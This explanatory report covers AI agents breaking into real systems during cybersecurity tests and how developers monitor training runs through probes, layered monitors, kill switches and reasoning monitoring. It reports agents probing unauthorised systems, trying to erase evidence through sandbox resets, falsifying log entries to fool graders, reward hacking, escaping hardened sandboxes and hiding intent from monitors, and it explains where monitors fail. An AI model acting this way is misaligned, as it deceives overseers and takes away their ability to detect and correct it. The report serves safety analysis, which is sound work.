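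When OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs behind the research model, it found that agents had increasingly probed systems they were not supposed to touch and shared data with each other without permission. Some of this behaviour had earned rewards. OpenAI had monitored many of its large reinforcement learning runs before the incident, but it did not specify in its August reports whether this was one of them. If it was, either the monitor failed to detect the trend or nobody acted on it.

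Extending the March monitor to the cyber tests might not have prevented the attack either. Some agents worked for days, and many of the runs ended early on 12 July, after the break-in had begun. A monitor that reviewed runs only after they finished would have been too late for these, and could have given an earlier warning only from agents that finished sooner.

### Missing and falsified records

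OpenAI first gave the investigators, METR and Redwood, about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out the limits of this sample, OpenAI supplied a much broader set, bringing the total to about 1,300.

To estimate how complete this set was, the investigators took 100 random messages from the message board and looked for the action that had produced each one. They concluded that they had a little over 90% of what agents did on the board between 7 and 13 July. The agents in the set had written well over 95% of the messages, so most of the missing material came from gaps in the transcripts the investigators had, rather than from agents missing entirely. Some gaps appeared when a sandbox was reset and lost its recent history, and some transcripts seemed to end early.

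The 10% loss is more serious because it may not have been random. Some agents were trying to trigger resets that would have erased evidence of their cheating. METR found no sign that they had succeeded by 13 July, but a successful attempt could have removed its own traces. A monitor reading the same records would have missed the same information.

About 7% of the transcripts also contained falsified entries, where the record showed a different command from the one the agent had run. The cases that METR found were small, obvious experiments. The agents were trying to fool the program that scored the test, and there was little sign that they meant to deceive people. METR's search missed some falsified entries that METR found by other means, so the true share is probably higher.

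OpenAI's technical report says that none of the attempts OpenAI observed had affected the logs that its scoring programs and monitors read. But METR found altered results in transcripts that OpenAI had supplied. Both statements could be true if the monitors read different logs from the ones METR received. In that case, an investigator's conclusions could depend on which logs they were given.

The agents do not seem to have tampered with their chains of thought. They often openly described their plans to deceive the scoring program there, apparently because they did not expect it to read their reasoning. So in this incident the reasoning was in some ways a more reliable record than the list of actions, and a monitor that read only the actions would have been easier to fool.

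The investigators could read only a small part of the material, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to do most of the analysis. It made mistakes that they did not catch for some time, and it often accepted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, it described a plainly malicious action without making clear that the action was malicious. METR found no specific instance of the model lying, but was not confident that it would have noticed one. Companies that use their own models as monitors face the same difficulty.

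### Similar incidents at Anthropic and Meta

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search 141,006 runs of its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the three incidents it found, in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems. The earliest dated from April. Anthropic had not noticed any of them, and neither had the two affected organisations it could reach.

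Anthropic had told these models they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake in an outside partner's test environment had left the connection open, so they reached the internet without breaking out of a sandbox. Each agent worked alone for 10 to 34 hours. In the incident that worries Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 real systems installed, and then used stolen credentials to enter a security company's database. Anthropic acknowledged that monitoring the test logs in real time would have helped it find the problem sooner.

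Anthropic's first search also had a coverage gap. It left out a group of transcripts that the company did not realise had internet access, and so missed a fourth incident, from January 2026. Anthropic found that incident in August while collecting records for METR, then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A scan for signs of internet access narrowed these to 9.2 million, about 2%, which Claude reviewed. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity.

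Because Anthropic had stored records, it was able to discover a break-in some seven months after it happened. But the first search depended on the company knowing which tests could reach the internet, and a configuration mistake can make that knowledge wrong. Starting with every transcript was much safer, though it required sorting more than 3,000 times as many transcripts.

Mythos 5 was also the model in the incident that UK AISI reported in August from its own cyber tests, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that Meta has also disclosed that its models hacked real systems during testing before release. These cases make it unlikely that the problem was limited to OpenAI. They also suggest that companies had been treating tests as safer than ordinary use, even though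 the tests combined their newest models with instructions to attack something.

### Whether the missing safeguards would have worked

OpenAI argues that the safeguards on its public products would have detected the incident, for example because its cybersecurity classifiers would have flagged the agents' answers as unsafe. METR did not investigate this, but thought the classifiers would probably have blocked many of the actions in the attack. However, the test itself consisted of hacking tasks, so classifiers that also flagged permitted attacks on the test programs would have stopped the whole exercise. That would not have shown that they could recognise when agents began attacking a real company.

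OpenAI also tested the instructions and surrounding software that its public products use. In early experiments, these made agents more than 100 times less likely to attack systems outside the test. This result concerns prevention and shows little about whether a monitor would have noticed the agents that still attacked.

OpenAI's *auto-review* system is closer to a monitor. When an agent's action needs special permission, a second model checks it first and can block it or refer it to the user. OpenAI ran auto-review on a sample of records from the incident and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record. Because auto-review checks individual actions, it could in principle allow an attack on a test program and block one on Hugging Face. OpenAI did not report how often auto-review would have interrupted legitimate test work.

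OpenAI's most specific claim is that the reasoning monitoring system it had in place by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. The timing is plausible because about 60 hours passed between the first message on the rebuilt message board and the first theft of Hugging Face's secrets, and agents discussed their actions quite openly. One wrote, "This is arguably unauthorized," and then called the plan risky.

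But OpenAI did not have the August system in July. OpenAI had also used its knowledge of the incident to improve the monitors it used to review past records, so the review tested them on behaviour it already understood. A fairer test would use incidents that the monitor's designers had never seen and report false alarms as well as catches.

Anthropic's results from running several safeguards on its three main incidents after the fact show why such a test matters. Its new live monitors, which can block actions, caught the behaviour reliably. Fable 5's cyber classifiers would have blocked all three incidents, and the classifiers that check autonomous actions in products such as Claude Code would have blocked two. New monitors that review the chain of thought afterwards missed the Mythos 5 incident. The model had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, despite strong evidence that it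 was not, and this led the monitors to conclude that no real harm was occurring.

OpenAI's agents mostly recognized that they were attacking a real company, and their reasoning revealed what they were doing. Mythos 5's reasoning helped to hide its actions, although Anthropic found no attempt to conceal evidence. A monitor that checks an agent's account against the evidence should do better than one that accepts the account. A separate monitor that looks only at actions offers some protection when the reasoning is misleading.

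The outside experts Booth interviewed in July, before OpenAI made its claims about monitoring, focused on containment. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, called sandboxes "notoriously insecure" and argued that an environment connected to a service for downloading software was never truly sealed. Nuclear plants, by contrast, often physically disconnect sensitive systems from the internet. On this view, production safeguards would have been a second line of defence for a test that should have had no route to the internet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, agreed that containment should improve but warned that even the best current practices may not be enough. The OpenAI employee similarly said that the company tries to fix each weakness after an escape but cannot anticipate everything a creative model will try.

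If containment fails, someone has to act on the alert. On 27 June responders traced an alert to the right test and found the message board, but they let the test continue. An agent's own statement that it was doing something unauthorised might have persuaded them to stop it. OpenAI has since tightened its rules. After the most severe alerts, staff must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

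## How OpenAI extended monitoring to its training runs, and what it cost

The 30-minute rule was part of a larger change. Before July, OpenAI mostly monitored the work it considered riskiest. Other training and testing could go unmonitored, even when the model had tools, such as the ability to run code. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that monitoring was now mandatory for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. After tests on 7 August suggested that Astra might be "critical" for cybersecurity, OpenAI extended the rule to everything Astra did with tools.

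The rule does not cover pre-training, when a model takes no actions, or reinforcement learning without tools, where a model can still learn to mislead a grader.

### How training can reward cheating

In reinforcement learning, the program or model that grades each attempt usually measures something simpler than what the developer wants, such as whether a set of tests passes. The model being trained can therefore score well by finding the answer key or by making the tests pass without fixing the code.

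Cheating is common in finished models. Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, examined three of the most capable open-weight models in *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026). On three widely used tests of agents, Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max cheated in 50% to 96% of attempts, depending on the model and the test. Goodfire's broad definition of cheating included copying a memorised solution when told to solve the problem afresh, which is much less alarming than breaking into a server.

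A simplified calculation shows how quickly a rare cheat can spread. Suppose that after each round the developer trains the model only on its successful attempts, and the model copies their mix of cheating and honest work exactly. Then:

new odds of cheating = old odds × (success rate of cheating ÷ success rate of honest attempts)

If cheating always succeeds and honest attempts succeed 20% of the time, the odds of cheating rise fivefold with each round of training. A model that starts by cheating in 1% of attempts cheats in about 5% after one round, 20% after two, 56% after three and 86% after four. Real training changes the model more gradually, but in the same direction.

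Now suppose a monitor catches 90% of the cheats and the developer scores those attempts as failures. Cheating then succeeds only 10% of the time, so its odds halve each round and it dies out. But on harder tasks, where honest attempts succeed only 5% of the time, the odds of cheating double each round despite the monitor. In this simple model, cheating spreads whenever the monitor's miss rate is higher than the honest success rate. On an impossible task the honest success rate is zero, so the model can learn only from cheats that the monitor missed. Developers therefore need to remove impossible tasks as well as catch cheats. Scoring flagged attempts as failures may also teach the model to hide its cheating from the monitor.

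An agent that can run code may also tamper with the training system by changing the grader, altering the logs or leaving information for later attempts to find. Training then updates the model using false scores, so one agent's tampering can affect what the model learns from other attempts. In a training run for the research model involved in the Hugging Face incident, some of the unauthorised probing and data sharing had earned rewards.

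If a monitor detects a problem late, the developer is left with a damaged model. The surest remedy is to retrain from a copy of the weights saved before the problem began, though the developer may not know exactly when that was. If a 30-day run uses 10,000 chips and staff discover a problem after three days, repeating those days takes 720,000 chip-hours, a tenth of the run. If they discover it after an hour, repeating that hour takes 10,000 chip-hours. The developer also has to discard any data that the damaged model produced for later training.

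### Four automated layers, then people

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) described a monitoring system with four automated layers, numbered 0 to 3. Each layer passes its most worrying cases to the next, and people respond to the cases that remain. The August announcement had already explained how the layers work together.

Layer 0 consists of activation probes, which check the model's internal activity at every token it generates, so they can react while an attempt is still under way. It is the only layer that has to run on everything. Goodfire considers it slow and prohibitively expensive to have a second language model judge each output, which is the main argument for starting with something cheaper.

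Layer 1 is a model that reviews what the probes have flagged. Layer 2 is an investigating agent that can work through a case in several steps. Layer 3 is a further automated investigation. Each stage uses more computation per case than the one before it. The later stages examine the monitored agent's tool use, any available reasoning and the full sequence of events for signs of unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards.

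OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting worrying activity. If an agent has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams together. This should make responders less likely to misjudge an alert because they have only some of the relevant information, as OpenAI's staff did in June and July.

This arrangement depends heavily on the probes because the later layers check only what the probes flag. Losses also compound across layers. If each of the four layers passes on 95% of the real cases it receives, about 81% reach a person (0.95^4).

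Goodfire's experiments give some independent evidence that probes can recognise cheating. The researchers first wrote simple artificial examples of code and looked for a difference in the model's activations:

v = average activations when cheating − average activations when honest

The result, *v*, is a direction in the space of possible activations. The further activations lie in that direction, the more they resemble the cheating examples. To check that *v* represented cheating rather than some accident of the examples, the researchers searched for the internet text that activated it most strongly. They found passages about computers designed to score well on speed tests without being fast in ordinary use, and about a program that hid information in an image to cheat at its task.

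Goodfire then built probes to detect this signal, and they caught cheating that monitors reading the chain of thought had missed. The probes also worked well on material unlike their training data. Goodfire sells tools for examining models, so it has an interest in the result, but the models are open-weight and other researchers can repeat the work.

Probes are harder to use during training than on the finished models in these experiments, because a probe is fitted to the activations of one version of a model and reinforcement learning keeps changing the model. A probe that worked at the start of a run may gradually become less accurate, so the developer has to keep testing it.

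### How OpenAI tests the system, and what it has found

OpenAI replays recorded incidents and simulated attacks to see whether the monitors catch them. It also audits its current internal traffic and has testers try to get past the monitors.

Recorded incidents are realistic, but there are few of them, and the monitors' designers already know what happened. Simulated attacks can be far more numerous, but UK AISI's tests showed that the share monitors catch depends heavily on who invents the attacks.

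An audit can estimate how much the monitors miss in real work, but if harmful behaviour is rare, reviewers must read many sessions. Suppose they read 3,000 randomly chosen sessions that the monitors passed and find nothing harmful. They can then be 95% confident that fewer than about one in 1,000 such sessions is harmful, which could still mean up to 10,000 harmful sessions among 10 million. To lower that limit to 100, they would have to read about 300,000 sessions and again find nothing. Only another AI model could read that many, and it might overlook the same things as the monitors.

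Training may produce more alerts than ordinary internal coding does, because models in development may not have finished their safety training. In August, Sam Altman told the journalist Alex Heath that OpenAI's unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment", according to remarks reproduced in the newsletter thezvi. He did not say how serious the behaviour was or how often it occurred.

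OpenAI also uses the results to judge the model itself. *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) lists monitoring during training and deployment alongside fixed tests and audits in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour. Fixed tests can mislead if a model recognises that it is being tested. Monitoring covers a much larger and more varied set of situations, although a training task can also look like a test to the model.

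### Stopping a run within 35 seconds

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a system for stopping models, which the company has built since July. That month, its responders took hours to begin halting the tests. The system connects every job in which a model runs on OpenAI's research computers, including the attempts a model makes during training, evaluations and data processing. Once someone decides to stop or pause a job, the system halts the model's output within 35 seconds.

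The 35 seconds cover only the last step. If the alert takes the full 30 minutes and staff spend another 30 deciding whether it is a false alarm, an agent can keep working for about an hour after the monitor first detects something suspicious. At 50 tokens a second, one agent would write 180,000 tokens in that time. Halting a model's output may not stop programs the agent has already started, so responders may also have to shut down other machines.

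OpenAI designed Control Room to keep working when other systems fail, and to stop the models if Control Room goes down. An agent that disabled it would therefore halt its own work, but an ordinary fault in Control Room could also interrupt a great deal of legitimate research.

According to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026), OpenAI now trains its models in an environment with no internet connection. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, the work stops automatically, without waiting for a person to decide. An automatic stop suits this case because the warning sign is clearer than most, since a model in an offline environment has no legitimate reason to be online.

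Monitoring still matters in an offline environment because its isolation may be flawed. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that when the company set its strongest models to attack the new environment, the models found ways to escape hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and ways to communicate between tasks meant to be separate. The planned exercise allowed OpenAI to deal with these weaknesses, but it also showed that agents can find routes that the engineers had overlooked.

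### What the 20% is a share of

In August OpenAI estimated that monitoring used compute equal to roughly 20% of "the inference compute being monitored", and said that the figure varied substantially between kinds of training and evaluation. The percentage is relative to the compute that the monitored models use to generate their attempts, not to all the compute used by a training run or by the company.

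The reinforcement learning run in the earlier example uses 20 operations per parameter to generate attempts for every six it uses for training. Monitoring adds 20% to the generation step, or four operations, so the whole run needs about 15% more computation (4 ÷ 26).

The share is even smaller for the company as a whole. The table shows a hypothetical company with 100,000 chips and rules on what to monitor similar to OpenAI's in August.

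| Work | Chips in use | Chips running monitored models | Extra chips for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning with tools | 26,000 | 20,000 | 4,000 |
| Evaluations with tools | 4,000 | 4,000 | 800 |
| Other internal use of the newest model with tools | 10,000 | 10,000 | 2,000 |
| Serving customers | 30,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Pre-training and other research | 30,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100,000 | 34,000 | 6,800 |

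The 20% overhead amounts to 6.8% of the company's computing. Extending the same monitoring to the chips that serve customers would take another 6,000 chips and raise the total to 12.8%. The total overhead therefore depends as much on how widely the company applies the monitoring as on the 20% rate.

Even an overhead of 20% is high compared with the roughly 1% that Anthropic adds by screening customers' requests for help with weapons. Both companies begin with probes, which need very little computation, so most of the difference probably comes from the later stages. Anthropic's second stage is a single small model that reads only a few percent of the traffic, whereas OpenAI's system carries out several rounds of investigation. A model needs roughly as many operations to read a token as a model of the same size needs to write it, so a 20% overhead would be enough for a reviewer as large as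 the agent to read a fifth of what the agent wrote.

OpenAI won't charge customers for the monitoring, according to *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* (Constantin, 2026). Absorbing the cost gives the company a reason to look for savings. It could make the probes more selective so that fewer cases reach the expensive stages, but the probes might then miss more.

Monitoring training runs intrudes less on privacy than monitoring customers or employees, because the model itself writes most of the text in a training attempt. But the records contain valuable secrets, including the company's training tasks and how it grades them. An agent that gained access to the records could learn to cheat more effectively.

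### The pauses, and the computing that OpenAI moved

Delays may have been the largest burden on OpenAI. Immediately after the Hugging Face incident, it stopped running frontier models on its research computers wherever the models could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored a limited, more secure way to run code, then decided job by job what could resume.

OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, including Astra, while it strengthened its research environments, tested them with attacks, and extended the monitoring. It delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run for longer while it used smaller runs to check the models' behaviour and the safeguards. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026), published in TIME, described this as a shift of resources toward safety. Altman said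 that OpenAI had "shifted a lot of compute" to alignment research and the new monitoring systems. This was 5 to 10% of the company's computing, and it came from training. OpenAI paused training a second time in September.

These costs overlap, so adding them would count some of them twice. The computing that OpenAI moved out of training presumably supplies at least part of the 20% overhead. If all of that computing went to monitoring, it could be enough to monitor models that use 25 to 50% of the company's computing. The true share is lower because some of the computing moved out of training went to alignment research.

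| Cost | What it applies to | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| About 20% more computation | The running of monitored models | As long as the monitoring continues |
| 5 to 10% of computing | The whole company's computing, moved out of training | Until OpenAI moves it back |
| Two-week pause in August | Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | Once |
| Run put on hold | The largest planned reinforcement learning run | No end date given in August |
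| Second pause | Training, in September | Once |

Two weeks is about 4% of a year, but a two-week pause does not necessarily waste 4% of a year's computing, since the chips can do other work. It mainly sets a company back against its competitors. Here the setback seems to have been modest, because OpenAI still released Astra in September.

Monitoring was one of several reasons for the delays. OpenAI was also rebuilding its sandboxes and networks, and wanted more evidence that its models were behaving as intended. In mid-August, a significant number of jobs involving Astra were still waiting to move to the new environments, with priority given to safety and alignment research. By late October, OpenAI said it had resumed frontier training with stronger defences. A company that had built the monitoring and containment before it needed them could have avoided much of the delay, but would still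 have had to pay for the extra computation.

### What Anthropic and other developers do

Anthropic saw no need to pause when OpenAI did, according to Constantin. It was already monitoring its reinforcement learning, and in its own tests the monitor reliably caught about 90% of known cheats. OpenAI was also responding partly to weaknesses in its research systems, which Anthropic did not necessarily share. But Anthropic had failed to notice its own models' break-ins during cybersecurity tests. Its confidence in August would have been more convincing if it had published how often the monitor caught cheats its designers had not seen before.

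The missed 10% is also a bigger problem if it is concentrated in certain kinds of cheating. If the monitor misses one attempt in ten at random, a cheat tried 1,000 times will produce about 900 flags, giving staff plenty of chances to notice it, but a kind of cheat that the monitor cannot recognise could be repeated 1,000 times without producing any. The one missed cheat that Anthropic has described, a wrong answer stated so confidently that the grading model accepted it, looks more like the second case, since the same trick may work on both the monitor and the grader.

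Anthropic also screens the tasks it uses for training. Screening can help even with cheats that no monitor detects, because a model has less to gain from cheating if a task is solvable and its grader is hard to fool. Goodfire suggests using monitors to find tasks that produce an unusual amount of cheating, so that the developer can check whether they are broken or impossible and fix them before training continues.

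Some flags from Anthropic's training never reach a human reviewer. This may be acceptable if a program discards the flagged attempt, since the model then learns nothing from it. But a program that handles attempts one at a time may not detect that hundreds of flags have the same cause. Grouping flags by task would help. If one broken task produces 900 flags, a person who reads a few of them can remove the task and prevent the rest. Without some human review, the developer also can't know how many flags are wrong.

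Most published figures on monitoring during training come from OpenAI and Anthropic. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, its policy for managing severe risks, provides for external evaluations "as appropriate". Such evaluations can show how a model behaves when tested, but not how often it cheated during training or whether anyone noticed. Developers of open-weight models at least let outsiders examine the finished model. By Goodfire's figures, Kimi, GLM and Qwen models cheat on at least half of their attempts at common tests, despite whatever checks their developers used during training.

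## Whether models' written reasoning will stay useful to monitors

Monitors at OpenAI and Anthropic rely heavily on what models write while they reason. In the Hugging Face incident, the agents' chains of thought often revealed more than the record of their actions. But newer models can do more without writing out their reasoning, and have more control over what their written reasoning shows. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in an essay that the company's ability to rely on this kind of monitoring is "progressively diminishing" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Astra is hard to monitor*).

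### Why plans tend to show up in the reasoning

A language model writes one token at a time. To produce each token it passes the text so far through a fixed stack of layers, so it can carry out only a limited number of steps in sequence before it has to write something. For a longer calculation it writes down intermediate results and reads them back, much as a person uses paper for long division. Roughly:

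tokens of reasoning needed ≈ sequential steps in the task ÷ steps the model can do per token

If a model can do 100 steps of reasoning per token, a task with 80 steps may not show up in its written reasoning, but one with 5,000 steps needs about 50 tokens of written reasoning. Breaking into an unfamiliar computer system usually takes many steps, so an agent that tries it will probably write down some of its plan.

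METR found that monitors caught an average of 80% of misbehaviour when they could read the model's reasoning, compared with 52% when they could not.

OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* also found that monitors with access to the reasoning did better than monitors that saw only actions, and that longer reasoning was usually easier to monitor. The paper scores a monitor by multiplying the share of misbehaviour it catches by the share of harmless cases it leaves alone. A monitor that catches 80% of misbehaviour and wrongly flags 10% of harmless cases scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, and one that flags everything scores zero. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* warned that these results might not hold if training methods, data or scale change.

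### What the measurements show

Researchers track two abilities that could make a model's written reasoning less useful to a monitor. One is solving hard problems without writing any reasoning. The other is *controllability*, which is how well the model follows instructions about what its reasoning should contain or leave out.

UK AISI measures the first ability with competition mathematics problems. It rates each problem by how long a strong student would need to solve it, then finds the difficulty at which the model gets half the problems right without written working. The table compares GPT-6 Astra with earlier models. The first and third rows come from UK AISI's tests, as reported in OpenAI's system card for Astra, and the fourth comes from OpenAI's own tests. The second row comes from UK AISI's December 2026 report, as covered by the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

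| Measure | Earlier models | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Maths without written reasoning, September | 3.6 minutes (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 30.9 minutes |
| Maths without written reasoning, December | at most about 6 minutes | about 40 minutes |
| Followed an instruction about its reasoning | 48% (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 93% |
| The same, for reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens | 1.7% (GPT-5.5 Thinking), 16.1% (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 60.9% |

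The maths result may be too high. UK AISI warned in September that Astra might have seen some of the problems during training. Control also weakens as the reasoning gets longer, and models still struggle to maintain it over tens of thousands of words. Both measures show what a model can do when researchers ask, which may be quite different from what it does in ordinary use.

The institute was still worried about the broader trend. In May 2026, *Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, drew on 25 interviews with experts to assess how oversight might erode. By December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that many of the properties monitors depend on were weakening, some faster than they had anticipated. Google DeepMind has also acknowledged that Gemini 4 Argon is harder to monitor than its predecessors.

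OpenAI tested more directly whether Astra could hide what it was doing. In one experiment, researchers gave the model a coding job and a secret maths problem that normally took it 1,000 to 32,000 tokens to solve. Astra could solve some of these problems while coding, but a monitor that read both its reasoning and its actions detected this every time. OpenAI concluded that Astra probably cannot conceal long reasoning inside innocent-looking text, and that the risk of evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

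Mowshowitz thinks this conclusion is too generous, because reasoning can help with a harmful plan without giving it away. Someone plotting a revolution, for example, can usefully write train times in a notebook even if the secret police will read it. The monitor's job was also easier in the maths test than in real use, because it knew to look for irrelevant mathematics, whereas a monitor in real use has to recognise a harmful purpose it has not been told about.

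In another test, researchers told Astra to attack a decoy system. When Astra did not know about the monitor, a monitor that read only its reasoning caught every successful attack. When the researchers mentioned the monitor, Astra wrote much less and the monitor caught a substantially smaller share, even though nobody had asked Astra to hide anything. A monitor that also saw Astra's actions still caught every attack.

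OpenAI replayed more than 54,000 internal coding tasks and found that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. This is some evidence that Astra is safer, but it could also mean that the monitor caught less of Astra's misbehaviour. For example, if Sol misbehaved in 1% of tasks and the monitor caught 90% of those cases, it would flag 0.9% of tasks. A flag rate of 0.45% for Astra could then mean that misbehaviour halved, or that it stayed at 1% and the catch rate fell to 45%. OpenAI's monitors read the models' actions as well as their reasoning, so the catch rate is unlikely to have fallen that far for obvious sabotage, but a fall that large is more plausible for subtle misbehaviour. *AI models are becoming unknowable* (Mills, 2026) observes that models may be getting safer and harder to monitor at the same time.

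Monitors also need to be able to see the reasoning and understand it. UK AISI could generally follow Astra's reasoning, but found it more compressed than that of earlier models, with more unclear phrases. Outside users normally get only a summary of the reasoning, which protects the developer's secrets. During UK AISI's long cyber tests, up to 80% of these summaries were missing. A monitor run by a customer or an outside evaluator could therefore lose much of its evidence even if OpenAI could still read and understand the full reasoning.

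### Why newer models need to write less

In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) studied how the two abilities change with pre-training, model design, reinforcement learning and training data written by other models. All of them worked at OpenAI at the time.

They compared pre-trained models by *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text:

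perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

Here *p* is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A model that always gives that token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and a model that always gives it one in four has a perplexity of 4. Lower is better, and reducing perplexity is the main aim of pre-training.

Models with lower perplexity were better at solving problems without written reasoning, and some design changes also improved this ability. Reinforcement learning and model-written data could increase models' control over their written reasoning. Wang and colleagues call these two abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, since a model that is good at maths without written reasoning may not be able to plan sabotage without it. They still expect written reasoning to become a less reliable guide as models become more intelligent.

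If this is right, models become harder to monitor largely because of the ordinary work of making them better. A developer could avoid every deliberate change that makes reasoning harder to read and still lose some monitorability with each new generation of models.

The effect of reinforcement learning on models' control over their written reasoning seems to have changed quickly. In March 2026 OpenAI found that models' reasoning was generally easy to monitor, and treated deliberate control over it as a possible future problem. According to Mowshowitz, the same research found that reinforcement learning reduced models' control. Tomek Korbak, who was investigating the change at OpenAI, reported in September that control had increased during Astra's reinforcement learning.

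### How training can teach a model to hide its intentions

Developers might be tempted to train models to write reasoning that looks better. Suppose a monitor reads the reasoning during reinforcement learning and lowers the score whenever the model writes that it plans to cheat. The model can then improve its score if it stops cheating, or if it still cheats but no longer writes about it.

A model may score much better by keeping its cheating out of its written reasoning than by not cheating. Suppose a success scores 1, an honest attempt at a hard task succeeds 20% of the time, cheating always succeeds, and the monitor gives a score of zero to 90% of the cheats that the model writes about. On average, an honest attempt scores 0.2, a cheat that the model writes about scores 0.1, and a cheat that the reasoning doesn't reveal scores close to 1. Training pushes the model toward whatever scores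 best, so it ends up cheating as much as before but leaving less evidence for the monitor.

In an experiment published in March 2025, OpenAI trained a reasoning model on coding tasks where it could cheat on the tests, and penalised it when a second model, acting as a monitor, found an intention to cheat in its reasoning. Cheating fell at first, but with continued training the model learned to cheat without revealing its intention, and the monitor missed much of it. OpenAI now has a policy against grading reasoning directly while it trains reasoning models.

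Keeping to such a policy has proved difficult. OpenAI later built an automated system to look for violations and found that it had accidentally graded reasoning in the training runs that produced GPT-5.4 Thinking and several of its smaller or faster models. OpenAI's analyses found no clear loss of monitorability, but the company could not rule out effects that are harder to measure.

Anthropic disclosed a similar mistake, which exposed the model's reasoning to the reward process in about 8% of training episodes. The effect is uncertain, but Mowshowitz notes that Claude models used to have much more control over their reasoning than OpenAI's models did, and suggests the mistake may be why. OpenAI's Astra has since caught up, though OpenAI says it put no direct pressure on Astra's reasoning. If that is true, a model's high level of control over its reasoning is not good evidence that the developer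 graded that reasoning.

Training can also affect a model's written reasoning indirectly. Pachocki points out that models increasingly mix their reasoning with messages to people, messages to other AI models and calls to tools. Developers have to supervise many of these exchanges, and what a model learns about writing messages may carry over into its reasoning. If a monitor reads the reasoning during training and the developer lowers the score of every attempt it flags, the developer is also indirectly grading the reasoning. Using the flags to find and fix broken tasks puts much less pressure on the model.

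### The dispute over Astra's design

In early September 2026, shortly before OpenAI released Astra, The Information reported that the company had built the model partly with a technique that could obscure its reasoning. The technique, called *recurrent depth* or a looped transformer, reduces the computing power needed for each prompt, according to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026).

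A looped model passes the text through some of its layers several times before writing the next token, so it can do more steps per token. In the earlier example, a model that could do 100 steps per token needed about 50 tokens of reasoning for a task with 5,000 steps. Doubling the steps per token would cut this to about 25 tokens, which still gives a monitor something to read, but multiplying them by 50 could cut it to a single token.

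The first commentators assumed that OpenAI might be heading toward the second case. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research wrote that this might be the worst single development for AI safety so far. He thought the loops in Astra were probably limited, but feared that OpenAI would increase them until the model did almost all its reasoning internally. Redwood had helped to investigate the Hugging Face incident, and the investigators had relied heavily on the agents' reasoning.

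Pachocki replied within hours that the depth of computation in OpenAI's frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". OpenAI attributed most of the loss of monitorability to the model being more intelligent. Pachocki's clarification reassured some critics. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, called it "great news", but urged companies to go no further in this direction. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was not very worried about a doubling, though he too feared that companies would keep adding loops.

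Mowshowitz accepts that Astra uses only a little recurrent depth but doubts that greater intelligence explains the rest. From earlier trends, he would have expected Astra to manage maths problems of five to nine minutes without written reasoning, but UK AISI measured about 30 minutes. Contamination or unreported changes in training could explain some of the gap. Pachocki's figure does not settle the question, because it compares Astra with a model from 2023. Outsiders would need to compare two versions of Astra that differ only in recurrent depth to isolate its effect. Wang and colleagues later found that some design changes improve unaided reasoning, which makes it harder to rule out Astra's design entirely as a cause.

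OpenAI's explanation is also less comforting. A company can stop using a design that makes models harder to monitor, but if monitorability falls simply because models become more capable, the company can preserve it only by finding a new way to protect it or by limiting capability.

People at OpenAI also disagreed about how much effort readable reasoning deserves. Joshua Achiam argued that it was always too fragile to serve as a long-term backstop, and that organising the field around it was unsound. Yonadav Shavit, who designed the chip-inspection scheme described earlier and now works at the OpenAI Foundation, answered that a tool's eventual failure is no reason to break it while it is useful and has no replacement. The two positions are compatible in practice, because a company can protect readable reasoning now without basing its long-term plans on it, provided it funds the alternatives.

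### What developers could give up

*Monitoring Monitorability* identifies a trade-off developers can make by replacing a large model that reasons briefly with a smaller one that reasons for longer. The smaller model can match the larger one's ability and be easier to monitor, but it uses more computation overall. If it uses half as much computation per token but needs three times as many tokens, each task takes 50% more computation. Customers would also wait longer for answers. The switch works only for tasks the smaller model can do at all, so it helps little with the hardest work at the frontier.

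A developer could also avoid or limit recurrent depth and give up the computing power it saves. The developer could train with less model-written data or less reinforcement learning, though both are now important to making models capable. Each choice would give an advantage to competitors that did not do the same.

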